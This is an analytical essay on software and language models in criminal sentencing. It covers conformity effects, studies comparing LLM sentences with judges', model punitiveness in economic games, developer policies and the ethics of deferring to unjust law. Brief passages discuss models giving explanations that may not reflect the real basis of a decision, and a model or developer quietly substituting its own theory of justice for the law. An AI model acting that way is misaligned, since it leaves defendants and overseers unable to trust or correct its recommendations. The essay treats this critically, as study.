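Suppose half of all judges give 8 months for a certain theft and half give 16, and the software warns about any sentence more than 3 months from the 12-month average. If every judge moves just far enough to avoid a warning, the sentences become 9 and 15 months. They are closer together, but the average is still 12. If 12 months was too long to begin with, the sentences are still too long on average.

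Suppose that only the lenient judges respond, because a short sentence looks more like the result of a bribe. If they move to 9 months and the others stay at 16, the average rises to 12.5. Nine months is still more than 3 months below the average, so the software warns them again. If this continues, they end up at 10 months and the average at 13. Sentences would become harsher although nobody had decided that thieves deserved longer ones. If only the harsh judges responded, the average would fall to 11. The Opinions do not distinguish between harsh and lenient deviations, so the effect would depend on which warnings judges and their supervisors take seriously.

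A court could reduce this pressure by giving judges information without a recommendation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) suggests showing a judge similar past cases and their sentences, with no predicted term. She could then see that a colleague gave a lighter sentence to a young man who had apologized, and decide whether that reason applies to her own case. The paper warns that even a tool used by judges may carry old biases, and that judges may rely on it too readily. Past cases also don't include milder punishments that no court has tried.

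### The effect on sentence length

No published study appears to have measured whether the Chinese or Malaysian tools made prison terms longer or shorter. A small working paper by Mingyang Chen, *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (2024), compared 523 Chinese judgments and found no significant link between how similar cases were and how much their sentences differed. It did not test the software. Its result could mean that Chinese courts still treat like cases differently, or that similar wording is a poor guide to whether two cases are alike.

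Evidence from elsewhere is also limited. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that algorithmic recommendations modestly affected people's predictions in laboratory studies. In an experiment with Chinese judges, citing a decision from another court changed how they interpreted a vague legal standard but did not shorten the sentences they gave.

Malaysia introduced its tool in stages, so researchers could compare how sentences changed in courts that began using it with sentences in courts that did not yet have it. They would need to report the average sentence as well as the spread, because the spread could narrow in ways that help or harm defendants. Defendants would benefit from conformity if very long sentences disappeared, but the spread would also narrow if judges stopped giving fines and sent everyone to prison for ten months.

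## Language models asked to pass sentence

The models in the CAIL2018 contest learned from case files and predicted prison terms in months. A general language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini learns from a far wider range of text, including judgments and sentencing guidelines as well as prisoners' memoirs, campaigns against solitary confinement and angry comments under crime reports. Nobody can tell from the training text alone which view of punishment such a model will express.

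What sentence is reasonable for a language model to give depends largely on what the user asks. Suppose a woman carried drugs because a dealer threatened her son. The statute requires at least five years, local judges usually give seven, and many people would think she should not go to prison at all. Seven years is a reasonable answer if the user asks the model to predict the judge's sentence, five if the user asks it to apply the law, and no prison if the user asks it to do what is just.

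*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) describes how courts in Brazil, China and the United States are bringing AI into the core work of judging as well as into administration. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* cites surveys suggesting that most American federal judges use AI tools in some way. Most of this use probably does not involve sentencing, but a judge who already has a chatbot open can easily ask it about a sentence.

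### Predicting the judge

Researchers in Israel asked language models to predict the sentences in real criminal cases. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) reports a strong correlation between the predictions and the sentences the courts had given. The models' sentences were also about as severe as the judges'. This second finding matters more for confinement norms, because a model that doubled every judge's sentence would still show a perfect correlation. Repeated runs of one model gave similar answers, and so did different models.

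This was a small pilot. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted its data in October 2024 as *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, a 4.4-kilobyte file with room for perhaps a thousand short numbers. The models they tested date from then or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Some of the judgments may also have been online, in which case the models could have learned the sentences the judges imposed during training.

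*AI in terrorism sentencing* found similar agreement for attempted murder cases in Israel's civilian and military courts, although the models had trouble with the circumstances of individual cases. As with the CAIL2018 predictions, a close match does not show whether the courts are too harsh.

### The average judge as the standard

A larger study, which Gazal (2026) presented in Hamburg in May, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. Each sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models in three ways: with no examples, with a few examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that the models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and that every model deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the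 judges themselves did.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, and they use the judges' average as a conservative substitute. They argue that a model which beats the judges on this accuracy measure is closer to any plausible correct answer, but this doesn't follow. Suppose three judges give 4, 6 and 8 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 1.33 years. A model that always gives 6 years and a model that always gives 7 both beat the judges on this measure. The table shows how far each would be from the correct sentence if it were known.

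| Correct sentence | Average error of the three judges | Error of the model that gives 6 years | Error of the model that gives 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 years | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 years | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If the judges' average is right, both models improve on the judges. If all three judges are too harsh and the correct sentence is 3 years, the six-year model is no better than the judges and the seven-year model is worse. The six-year model would still score slightly better than the judges on a measure that penalized large errors more heavily, because it avoids the eight-year sentence. But a model that stays close to the judges' average cannot correct an error they all share.

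Less disparity between judges would reduce a defendant's risk of getting eight years, but also his chance of getting only four.

### Applying the law

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried rewriting the prompts to make it behave more like a judge, but this did not work.

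Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the judges' results in the comparison are uncertain. The case was also an appeal, so it is a better test of how a model treats precedent than of how long a prison sentence it would impose.

In another experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

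A model that ignored defendants' manner would benefit some of them. A judge who responds to sympathy may be gentler with a well-spoken student than with a sullen man who did the same thing, but the model would treat them alike. It would also respect the legislature's choices, which voters can change.

Posner doubts that this sort of formalism makes a good judge. In an April 2026 lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Models learn from what he calls the "official story" of the law, the reasons judges publish, which reveals little about the pressures and motives behind their decisions. The IPP supports his point, because a model trained on IPP judgments would treat findings of dangerousness as the judges' own assessments, including those they made only because the statute required them.

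Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Everyone knew that Eric Loomis could not see the formula behind his COMPAS score. But a defendant whose judge relied on a language model might get several fluent paragraphs of explanation and have no way to tell whether they gave the real reasons for the decision. Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of their first experiment, that AI should support judges rather than replicate everything they do.

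### Law or justice, but rarely both

The most informative study for this question compares instructions directly. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran six experiments with short fictional cases in which a legal rule conflicted with the circumstances. They collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Newer models have since replaced the three models they tested.

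The people balanced the rule against the circumstances, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasoning, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules.

A human judge sentencing the woman who carried drugs might keep to the statute but give her the minimum of five years instead of the usual seven, or look for a lawful reason to go lower. A model that behaved like those in the study might impose the full legal penalty under one instruction and let her go under the other. Whoever writes the instruction would then decide much of her sentence before the model had read any facts about her. That could be a software supplier, and the judge might never see the instruction. The local tables that turn a PSA score into a recommendation have a similar effect, but officials know the tables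 exist.

Katz and Zamir also tried to make the models less rigid. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect, although both affect people. The models became somewhat less formalistic when asked to consider sympathy for the people in the case, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people. This is compatible with the close match in the Israeli pilot, because a model can get the average severity right and still miss how judges adjust a sentence for one person's circumstances.

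Neither "follow the law" nor "do justice" is a safe instruction if the norm may be wrong. A model told to follow the law will apply an unjust statute as faithfully as a just one. Telling it to do justice instead avoids this problem, but the defendant then depends on the idea of justice the model acquired in training, which no voter approved and which may differ between models from different companies.

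Katz and Zamir found much less random variation in the models' decisions than in people's. They think this is usually a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks. If 100 judges hear 1,000 cases each and one has a mistaken view of some offense, the mistake affects at most 1,000 people. If all 100 rely on one model with the same mistaken view, the mistake could affect 100,000. Disagreement between judges can also draw attention to a bad rule, because lawyers appeal and higher courts have to choose between the conflicting views.

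### Influences that should not matter

A model that rules consistently on identical facts can still treat a defendant unfairly in other ways. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes a study in which AI "judges" were very persuadable and tended to side with the stronger advocate. Human judges also respond to good advocacy, but a poor defendant with an overworked lawyer would gain little from a machine with the same weakness.

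*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT 5 along with DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were even more likely than people to rate someone's character higher because that person had been wronged. They were slightly less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one impressive quality improves the judgment of everything else, and much less influenced by credentials. The paper considers this a modest improvement on human judgment overall, but concludes that the answers vary too much between models and runs for courts to use the models now.

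*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analyzed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models and found that heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The difference was largest when the defendant's sexual orientation mattered to the scenario. Courts have historically treated gay people worse than others, so a model that simply copied that prejudice would probably have given LGBTQ defendants longer sentences.

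Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, argues that AI justice can only reproduce the racism that people have put into the justice system. The evidence from bail and sentencing tools gives him good reason to worry about race, but the result for sexual orientation suggests that "only" is too strong. Developers train a language model further after it has learned from old text, and that training may add new biases or overcorrect the old ones.

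### Parole and "rehabilitative bias"

*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared decisions by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with the human decisions in 150 Israeli parole cases involving sexual, drug and violent offenses. The models agreed with the human decision in 56% to 68% of cases. They also showed what the researchers call a consistent "rehabilitative bias", which apparently means they were more likely than the human decision-makers to favor release or treatment.

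This agreement is weak as a prediction of what the authorities would do. If they had refused parole in 60% of the cases, a rule of refusing everyone would have agreed with them 60% of the time. The direction of the disagreements could still matter a great deal. A model with 68% agreement disagrees with the authorities in 48 cases, and if it recommended releasing someone they had kept in prison in all 48, following its recommendations would have freed almost a third of the group.

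Calling the models' decisions biased takes the human decisions as the standard. As with bail, nobody can check whether the models were too lenient towards prisoners who stayed in prison. The human decision-makers may have known more, for example from watching a prisoner at his hearing. They may also have been too cautious because they feared blame, a pressure that judges in Virginia described. A language model doesn't face that pressure, which could make its decisions fairer or more reckless.

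*Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) reports a similar result from a mock jury experiment. It tested three models that are now out of date (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on a case that human volunteers had already judged. The models convicted 21% of the time and the people 49%. The difference could equally reflect mercy or the formalism that Posner describes, because a juror who takes "beyond reasonable doubt" very literally will often acquit.

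The parole and jury results are the best evidence that a language model does not automatically adopt the harshness of past court records. The most likely reason they differ from the Israeli sentencing pilot's results is that the pilot asked for predictions, whereas the parole and jury studies asked the models for their own decisions.

### What models say about punishment

*Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models since replaced by newer ones, whether it is better to have the death penalty. It asked in Japanese, English, Spanish and French, and scored the answers from −1 for no to 1 for yes. Gemini scored −1 in all four languages. GPT-4o mini scored −1 in English and Spanish, −0.9 in French and −0.6 in Japanese. These answers hardly changed when the researchers presented the opposite view, although GPT-4o mini completely reversed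 its English answer to another question, about legal limits to gaming at home.

The same models answered less consistently about assisted suicide. When asked in Japanese whether the law should punish it, both answered with a firm yes, but in the other three languages both leaned clearly towards no. A court in Tokyo could therefore get a more punitive answer than a court in Paris from the same model. A model's confinement norm may partly reflect the norms of people who write in the language of the question.

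The Crime Prevention Research Center, a group critical of gun control, surveyed 15 chatbots in March and August 2024. Its head reported the results in *AI Chatbots Are Programmed To Spew Democrat Gun Control Narratives*, published in The Federalist. The group asked the chatbots how much they agreed with various claims, such as that the death penalty or longer prison terms deter crime, and scored the answers as progressive or conservative. No chatbot's answers on crime were conservative overall, and on average the answers had moved further left by August.

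The survey has a serious weakness as evidence of moral views, because whether long sentences deter crime is a factual question. Someone may doubt that they do and still believe that murderers deserve them. The survey also scores answers by political side, so no answer can count as simply correct. Still, the group appears to have caught a real error. Two chatbots said there was little evidence that higher arrest and conviction rates deter crime, which contradicts the research on the certainty of punishment that Nellis and Barry cite. A chatbot with a general bias against punishment may make this error, so a judge should not treat leniency as a better reason than harshness to trust it.

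### Punishment in economic games

A model's stated opinions may not match how it behaves when it can punish someone. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a game in *Outraged AI* in which one player divides 30 points between himself and another. An observer with 10 points of her own sees the split and can either leave it alone or spend points, from 0 to 9 depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated players run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

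All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 44.9 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a person would punish in 30% of rounds, for example, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 11.7 gives odds of 5, so o3-mini would punish in about 83% of the same rounds.

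How punishment varied with the offence matters more than how often it occurred. People punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as they had to give up more to punish. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as the split became more unfair. A divider who keeps 16 points has taken one more than his fair share, but loses all 16 if punished. A court that worked like this would impose the same sentence for minor and serious thefts.

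Some of the excess came from asking players to report their feelings before deciding, which raised punishment among both people and models. The increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. The two models designed to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the others and behaved more like people. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose.

These models are all out of date, but a newer study found something similar. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had groups of simulated players contribute to a common fund and let them pay to punish one another. Across the models, players bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs. In experiments with people, punishment usually keeps contributions up, but here contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on it. Two Qwen3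 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. With only 11 models, this does not prove that punishment caused the decline.

Losing points in a game is very different from spending years in prison. The punisher also bears a loss in these games, so they provide little evidence of how a model would weigh harm to a prisoner. Opposing execution is also consistent with fining every cheat, and plenty of people support both positions. But the games do show that a model's opposition to the death penalty is poor evidence that it would give proportionate sentences for ordinary crimes.

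### Questions about confinement itself

None of these surveys of models included questions about whether it is acceptable to hold someone alone in a cell for two months, to jail a man for 30 years, or to detain a woman before trial on a 7% risk. Tests of current models on such questions are hard to find, although these practices affect far more people than the death penalty.

Such a test would need to ask models for decisions as well as yes-or-no answers. A researcher could describe a prisoner who had spent 20 days in isolation for refusing orders and ask several models whether this was acceptable. She could place the prisoner in a New York prison that followed the state's 15-day limit, in a Michigan prison in 2020, and in an unnamed prison with no mention of the law. If a model called the isolation unacceptable only in New York, its judgment would depend on the local rule. If it called the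 isolation unacceptable in all three, she could ask it to recommend housing for the prisoner and see whether it still chose isolation when a prison's files showed that staff usually did.

The second step is necessary because a model's recommendations can differ from its stated opinions. A model may call prolonged isolation cruel in an essay and still recommend it on a classification form with four options, which is the task a prison would use it for.

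### "Physically restrained"

Judges have so far openly used chatbots for a narrower purpose, to find out what words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the American South, first did so in a 2024 insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping. That question did not affect the outcome. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he did it again in an appeal over a prison sentence.

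Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. Federal sentencing guidelines add two levels to the offense if the robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court had to decide whether pointing a gun counted. For a person with little or no criminal record, moving from level 20 to level 22 raises the recommended range from 33–41 months to 41–51 months. Newsom agreed with his colleagues that the court's earlier decisions settled the matter against Deleon. But in a separate opinion he described asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The answers varied in wording but had a common core, which he thought made them a useful check on a judge's own sense of the words.

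His experiment is modest, and he was open about it, unlike a judge who asks a chatbot privately. The idea behind it is also attractive. If a statute means what ordinary people would take it to mean, a defendant should not serve eight more months because a judge has an eccentric view of the word "restrained". A model trained on a vast amount of ordinary writing might be a better guide to that meaning than one judge's intuition.

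Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a study by a researcher named Chen, who was inspired by Newsom's writing. She sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to test whether they could pass as an ordinary reader of legal texts. According to a member of an American Bar Association task force on AI, her research showed that the models do not currently interpret texts as people do.

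Better models might fix that problem, but they would not answer the objections in Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025). Pruss and Allen argue that working out an ordinary meaning always involves choices, such as how to phrase the question, so a judge who consults a chatbot still exercises discretion, but less visibly. They also argue that deciding what a legal term covers is partly deciding what the law ought to do. Finally, they argue that taking legal meaning from a crowd has no democratic legitimacy, and that this becomes clearer the better a model imitates ordinary speakers.

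The objection about legitimacy is persuasive in Deleon's case. People who wrote about restraint in novels and news stories were not deciding how long a robber should stay in prison, and many would have chosen their words differently if they had been. The objection about hidden choices is less damaging, because a judge who picks one dictionary over another also makes a choice. Newsom could answer it by publishing his exact questions and all the replies.

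### What the developers prescribe

Developers also try to shape how their models answer moral questions. Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave, asks it to be even-handed on contested political subjects and normally to keep its opinions on them to itself. The January 2026 version also tells Claude to keep a strong default of conventional behavior and to suspect its reasoning if it leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share. But the document also says that Claude's ethics should not be limited by the mistakes of its time and place.

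Anthropic's instructions to Claude support conflicting views of confinement. Most people accept prison, so Claude's default toward conventional behavior favors accepting it too. Most people also oppose torture, but critics and defenders of solitary confinement disagree about whether months of isolation amount to torture. Anthropic has good reasons for its caution, since a model that acted on its own theory of justice could do great harm if the theory were wrong. But this caution may also make Claude slow to act on a moral insight that most people have not yet reached.

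OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, asks them to present the main views fairly on contested moral questions, but to say plainly that something is wrong when it obviously violates fundamental human rights, with slavery as the example. United Nations rules prohibit more than 15 days of solitary confinement, but many American prisons still use it for longer, so a model could reasonably treat the practice as either contested or obviously wrong. The word "obviously" makes the answer depend on present opinion, and slavery might have counted as contested under the same rule in 1800.

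In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited customers from using Claude to decide on parole or sentencing. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including law enforcement and legal matters. A judge who read a chatbot's recommendation and then signed the sentence herself would seem to satisfy OpenAI's rule. How much protection her review gives depends on whether she returns to her own habits, as the judges in Kentucky did, or seldom departs from the recommendation, as the immigration officers did with their tool.

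Such rules are easiest to enforce against a company that sells sentencing software. They will be much less effective against a judge who types the facts of a case into a chatbot on her own computer. Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI without always acknowledging it. A court could also download a model such as DeepSeek-R1, which its developer lets anyone run, and use it to recommend sentences without going through either company.

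## What following a sentencing norm means when the norm may be wrong

A developer who tells a model to follow sentencing norms could mean at least four things. The model could predict what courts will do, apply the law in force, or endorse the usual sentence as right. Or it could apply the principles people use to justify the norm, such as making the punishment fit the crime, even where practice departs from them. In easy cases all four lead to much the same sentence, so the developer may never notice having chosen one. The choice matters in hard cases, since the models Katz and Zamir tested largely ignored justice when told to follow the law.

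### One case and four answers

Weldon Angelos, a 24-year-old music executive in Utah with no significant criminal record, sold an informant eight ounces of marijuana on three occasions. The informant saw a pistol at two of the sales, and the police later found more guns at Angelos's home. At the time, federal law added five years for a first count of having a gun while dealing drugs and 25 years for each further count, even if one jury convicted on all of them. Angelos's three counts added 55 years to his sentence for the drugs.

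In *United States v. Angelos*, Judge Cassell (2004) called this sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational" but imposed it. The table shows what a model might have recommended under each meaning of "following the norm."

| What the model does | Answer for Angelos | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the outcome | 15 years | The plea bargain that prosecutors offered |
| Applies the law | 55 years and a day, perhaps with a request for clemency | The gun statute |
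| Endorses the law as right | At least 55 years, and no reason for clemency | A belief that Congress chose a just penalty |
| Applies the principle of proportion | About 8½ to 10 years | The federal guidelines: 78 to 97 months for the drugs and about two years for the guns |

The prediction of 15 years would have been reasonable because most federal defendants plead guilty, but Angelos rejected the offer and went to trial. The last answer depends on which principle the developer picks. The congressman who proposed the gun law in 1968 said it was meant to persuade criminals to leave their guns at home. Someone who cares mainly about deterrence might want more than ten years.

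Cassell applied the law without endorsing it. The jurors had recommended 18 years on average, and he asked the president to reduce the sentence to no more than that. If a sentencing tool had printed only "55 years", he could not have known whether this meant that the law required the sentence or that Angelos deserved it.

### The argument for deference

Congress wrote the penalty that Angelos received, and voters can replace its members. A recent ruling on the same gun law relies on this argument. In 2018 Congress stopped requiring the extra 25 years for first-time offenders but left the sentences of people already in prison unchanged. Daniel Rutherford, who had committed two armed robberies in 2003, was serving a minimum of 32 years for his gun offenses. The minimum today would be 14. In *Rutherford v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), six of the nine justices held that this gap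 cannot count as a reason for early release. They feared that judges could otherwise shorten any mandatory sentence they found too harsh, although setting punishments is the legislature's job.

If a judge must defer to Congress, a software company that nobody elected or appointed surely has less right to overrule it. If a developer considers 55 years cruel and quietly makes his tool recommend 20, the judge has no way of knowing that the recommendation reflects the developer's opinion. A rival who thinks courts are too soft could raise sentences the same way. Two people who did the same thing would then get different terms because their courts bought different software, which would defeat the purpose of consistency. This is a strong argument against softening sentences in secret, but it does not rule out objecting openly, as Cassell did.

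The appeal to democracy is weaker than it looks, however. Cassell says that the House member's amendment was proposed and enacted in a single day, without hearings, and that its original wording would have let him add as little as three years to Angelos's sentence. Later Congresses raised the penalties, and in 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that a second count in the same trial is a repeat offense. The 55 years resulted from 36 years of such decisions. The people who serve these sentences also have little say in them, because all but two states bar people in prison for felonies from voting. Congress did fix the rule, but 14 years after Cassell asked it to.

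### Judges who enforced slave law

In *Justice Accused* (1975), the legal scholar Robert Cover studied a much starker conflict between law and conscience, that of American judges who opposed slavery but returned people to it under the Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850. *Justice Accused at 45* (Levinson and Graber, 2022) quotes several of them. Joseph Story of the Supreme Court wrote that the international slave trade began "in corruption, and plunder, and kidnapping". He nevertheless upheld the 1793 act in 1842, and he told a friend that he took his standard of duty as a judge from the Constitution. His colleague John McLean thought that judges could not rule by natural right, because people disagreed too much about what it required.

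*Review of “Justice Accused”* (Ely, 1975) lists the four justifications that Cover found in the judges' opinions: an orderly society depended on respect for constitutional limits, the power to end slavery belonged to other parts of government, the union of the states was at risk, and judges had sworn an oath. A thoughtful person could accept any of these, but Cover objected that the judges had more freedom than they admitted. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, relied on precedent much more heavily in slavery cases than in injury or labor cases. In Cover's view, such judges needed to "hide the extent of their decisional power from themselves".

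The best argument against deference is that a judge who has decided to defer may stop looking for the milder outcomes the law allows. This argument applies even to someone who thinks judges should obey unjust laws. In the Angelos case, Cassell did look for a milder outcome. Prosecutors wanted at least 61½ years, and he cut the part of the sentence for the drugs to a single day. Developers who train a model to match past sentences leave out this search, because the model learns only what judges usually chose, not what else they could lawfully have done.

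Ely doubts parts of this history. Story once suggested appointing federal commissioners to help enforce the fugitive slave laws, so his opposition to slavery may have been lukewarm, and McLean wanted to be president. Ely also thinks Cover was too quick to treat national unity and public order as excuses, because slavery itself was not at issue in any of the cases, and a braver ruling would have freed a few people at the risk of worsening the conflict between North and South. These are fair criticisms of Cover's account of the judges' motives, but they weaken his point about discretion less, because a judge can overlook a lawful choice whatever his motive.

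### A machine in the judge's place

Abolitionists disagreed about what an antislavery judge should do. Some thought he should resign, while others wanted him to declare laws contrary to natural right invalid. Ely thinks neither course had much chance of success. A points system can't resign, so the decision to refuse falls to people. A developer can turn down a contract, an official can decline to buy the tool, and a judge can ignore it.

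Ellmann's *To Resign or Not to Resign* asks when judges in apartheid South Africa, where most people had no say in the laws, could rightly stay on the bench. One reason to stay is that a judge can sometimes rule in favor of the person in front of her. A developer on a sentencing project has a similar reason to stay if he can still change the permitted options or the accuracy measure. If the court has already fixed both, he can do little except make the tool work better.

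Software could produce something like a dissent. For Angelos, it could have stated the legal minimum and added that this was longer than the sentences for aircraft hijacking, second-degree murder or rape, a comparison Cassell made. The judge could check those facts. But the objection would be the developer's, and officials would soon skip a warning that appeared on every mandatory sentence. Cassell's objection carried weight because a judge had signed it. He was still pressing it in February 2016, when NDTV (2016) reported that he had written to President Obama on Angelos's behalf. Angelos left prison later that year.

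The comparison with slave law also understates how many people a tool can affect. Ely could say that each judge's rulings touched only a few fugitives, but a state's courts might use one tool in every case. The 1850 act suggests a closer parallel in how it paid the federal commissioners who heard these cases. Levinson and Graber note that they received $10 for sending a person back to slavery and $5 for setting him free. An honest commissioner could disregard the extra $5, but a similar difference in training scores would change a model's answers, because developers adjust it towards whichever answers score higher.

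### Cruelty measured by current practice

The US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments". Since *Trop v. Dulles* in 1958, the Supreme Court has often interpreted the ban according to "evolving standards of decency". The justices look at which punishments legislatures allow and how often courts impose them, then add their own judgment. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), they banned life without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of a crime in which nobody was killed. Most states' laws allowed this sentence, but the Court gave more weight to the fact that only about 125 people in the country were serving it, most of them in Florida.

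This test becomes circular if software influences how often courts impose a sentence. Suppose 1,000 defendants a year qualify for a harsh penalty and judges impose it on 20 of them. A defense lawyer can argue that the country has largely rejected it. Courts then adopt a tool trained on records from a harsher period. It recommends the penalty for 300 defendants, and judges agree in 150 of those cases. The penalty now looks fairly ordinary, and a court that counts these sentences as evidence of public morality is partly counting the tool's recommendations. A lenient tool could make a penalty so rare that a court struck it down, even though no legislature had voted against it. Defenders of present practice therefore have as much reason to worry as its critics.

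The danger is limited for now because the Court has used the test mainly for executions and for life sentences for young people, and the American tools that researchers have studied changed most sentences only slightly. For adults' prison terms, judges ask whether a sentence is grossly disproportionate to the crime, partly by comparing it with penalties for other crimes and for the same crime in other states. Cassell thought these comparisons favored Angelos, but he felt bound by a 1982 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a 40-year sentence for a man with about nine ounces of marijuana.

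Courts could reduce the circularity by having judges record the sentence they have in mind before they see a recommendation, so that later courts could count those first choices. In 1972, Justice Thurgood Marshall proposed judging the death penalty instead by whether people would find it acceptable if they were fully informed about it. Software could not distort that standard by changing how often judges impose a sentence, but somebody would have to guess what informed people would think.

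### Whether better tools entrench prisons or shrink them

*"Fair" Risk Assessments* (Green, 2018) argues that a fairer tool can help an unfair system survive. If a court can say that a neutral formula chose whom to jail, people may stop asking why the court jails so many. Green also points out that sentencing has several purposes, but developers have good data only on reoffending. A score may therefore lead judges to give more weight to incapacitation, although nobody voted for that change. Officials can also make a tool meant to release people stricter by moving the cut-off, and present this as a technical adjustment.

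Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, takes nearly the opposite view in *Just Algorithms* (2021). He argues that well-regulated risk assessment tools could help the United States safely dismantle much of its prison system, because they can identify the many prisoners who pose little danger. He also thinks they could give reformers leverage against draconian sentences and the plea bargains that depend on them. That might have helped Angelos. Prosecutors warned him that if he refused 15 years, they would add charges that could bring more than 100. They could not have made that threat if his sentence had depended on a tested estimate of his risk.

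Nobody has measured whether risk scores make the public more willing to accept prison, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Green's warning about officials changing the rules has better support, since Louisiana turned a rehabilitation tool into a bar to parole. His own example, from New Jersey, is less convincing. The attorney general's office there pressed courts to detain everyone arrested on certain gun charges, whatever their scores, so officials were bypassing the tool rather than using it to justify detention. Slobogin can cite the New York estimate that better predictions could greatly reduce jailing, but Kentucky and Virginia achieved much less when they gave scores to judges and let the judges ignore them.

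Slobogin's hopes would be more realistic if a low risk score were binding on the state. A law could, for example, require courts to release anyone below a set risk unless prosecutors proved a specific danger. Green would probably reply that legislators willing to pass such a law could end detention for minor charges without using scores. He thinks such reforms should come before new tools. He seems to be right about minor charges, but courts will still need some way to decide whom to hold on serious ones.

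### Pricing confinement and setting expiry dates

Green's objection that scores leave out whatever nobody has measured is also a reason to measure the harm of confinement. A tool could report, instead of a recommendation, the value of D, the harm of detention, at which the result of the cut-off formula changes. If the chance of harm is 15% and the size of that harm (H) is 10, that value is 1.5. A defense lawyer could then argue that two months in jail would do more harm than that to a woman with small children, and a prosecutor could argue that H should be higher.

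Elected officials could also set D themselves and publish it. They might choose a number close to zero, and any number will look more precise than it is. But a county that uses a cut-off has already put some value on detention, and publishing that value would at least let people object to it.

Another remedy is to make a tool's approval expire after a few years, or immediately if the relevant law changes. The developer would then have to refit the tool before courts could use it again. This would mean removing or correcting the old cases, even if few were left to learn from, because adding new cases to them is not enough. If a model had learned from 900 gun sentences of 32 years and the developer added 100 sentences of 14 years under the 2018 law, the average sentence in its data would still be 30.2 years.

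Refitting updates a model when legislators change the law. It would not have shown that the old gun penalty was unjust while that penalty was in force, and if Congress lengthened sentences, a refitted model would reflect the longer sentences. Refitting also doesn't help people sentenced before a reform, who may stay in prison under the old rule, as people with IPP sentences did in England and Wales.

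### Software that looks for unjust sentences

Software could help some of these people by finding old sentences that a court should review. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, which legislators later extended to past cases, lets prisoners challenge their sentences with statistics showing racial disparities. In 1987 the US Supreme Court had required a defendant to prove intentional discrimination in his own case. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes Redo.io, a free platform Komarla founded, with 95,000 California prison records. A lawyer chooses a group of similar cases, such as robberies with a gun in one county. Ordinary code compares how often people of different races received a certain penalty, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, writes up the results.

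The write-up needs care because the statistics are easy to misread. Suppose that 40 of 100 Black defendants and 25 of 100 white defendants received an extra term for using a gun. The relative risk is 0.40/0.25, or 1.6, so the Black defendants were 1.6 times as likely to receive it. The odds ratio is (40/60)/(25/75), or 2. Both figures are correct, but a court that read the odds ratio as "twice as likely" would overstate the disparity.

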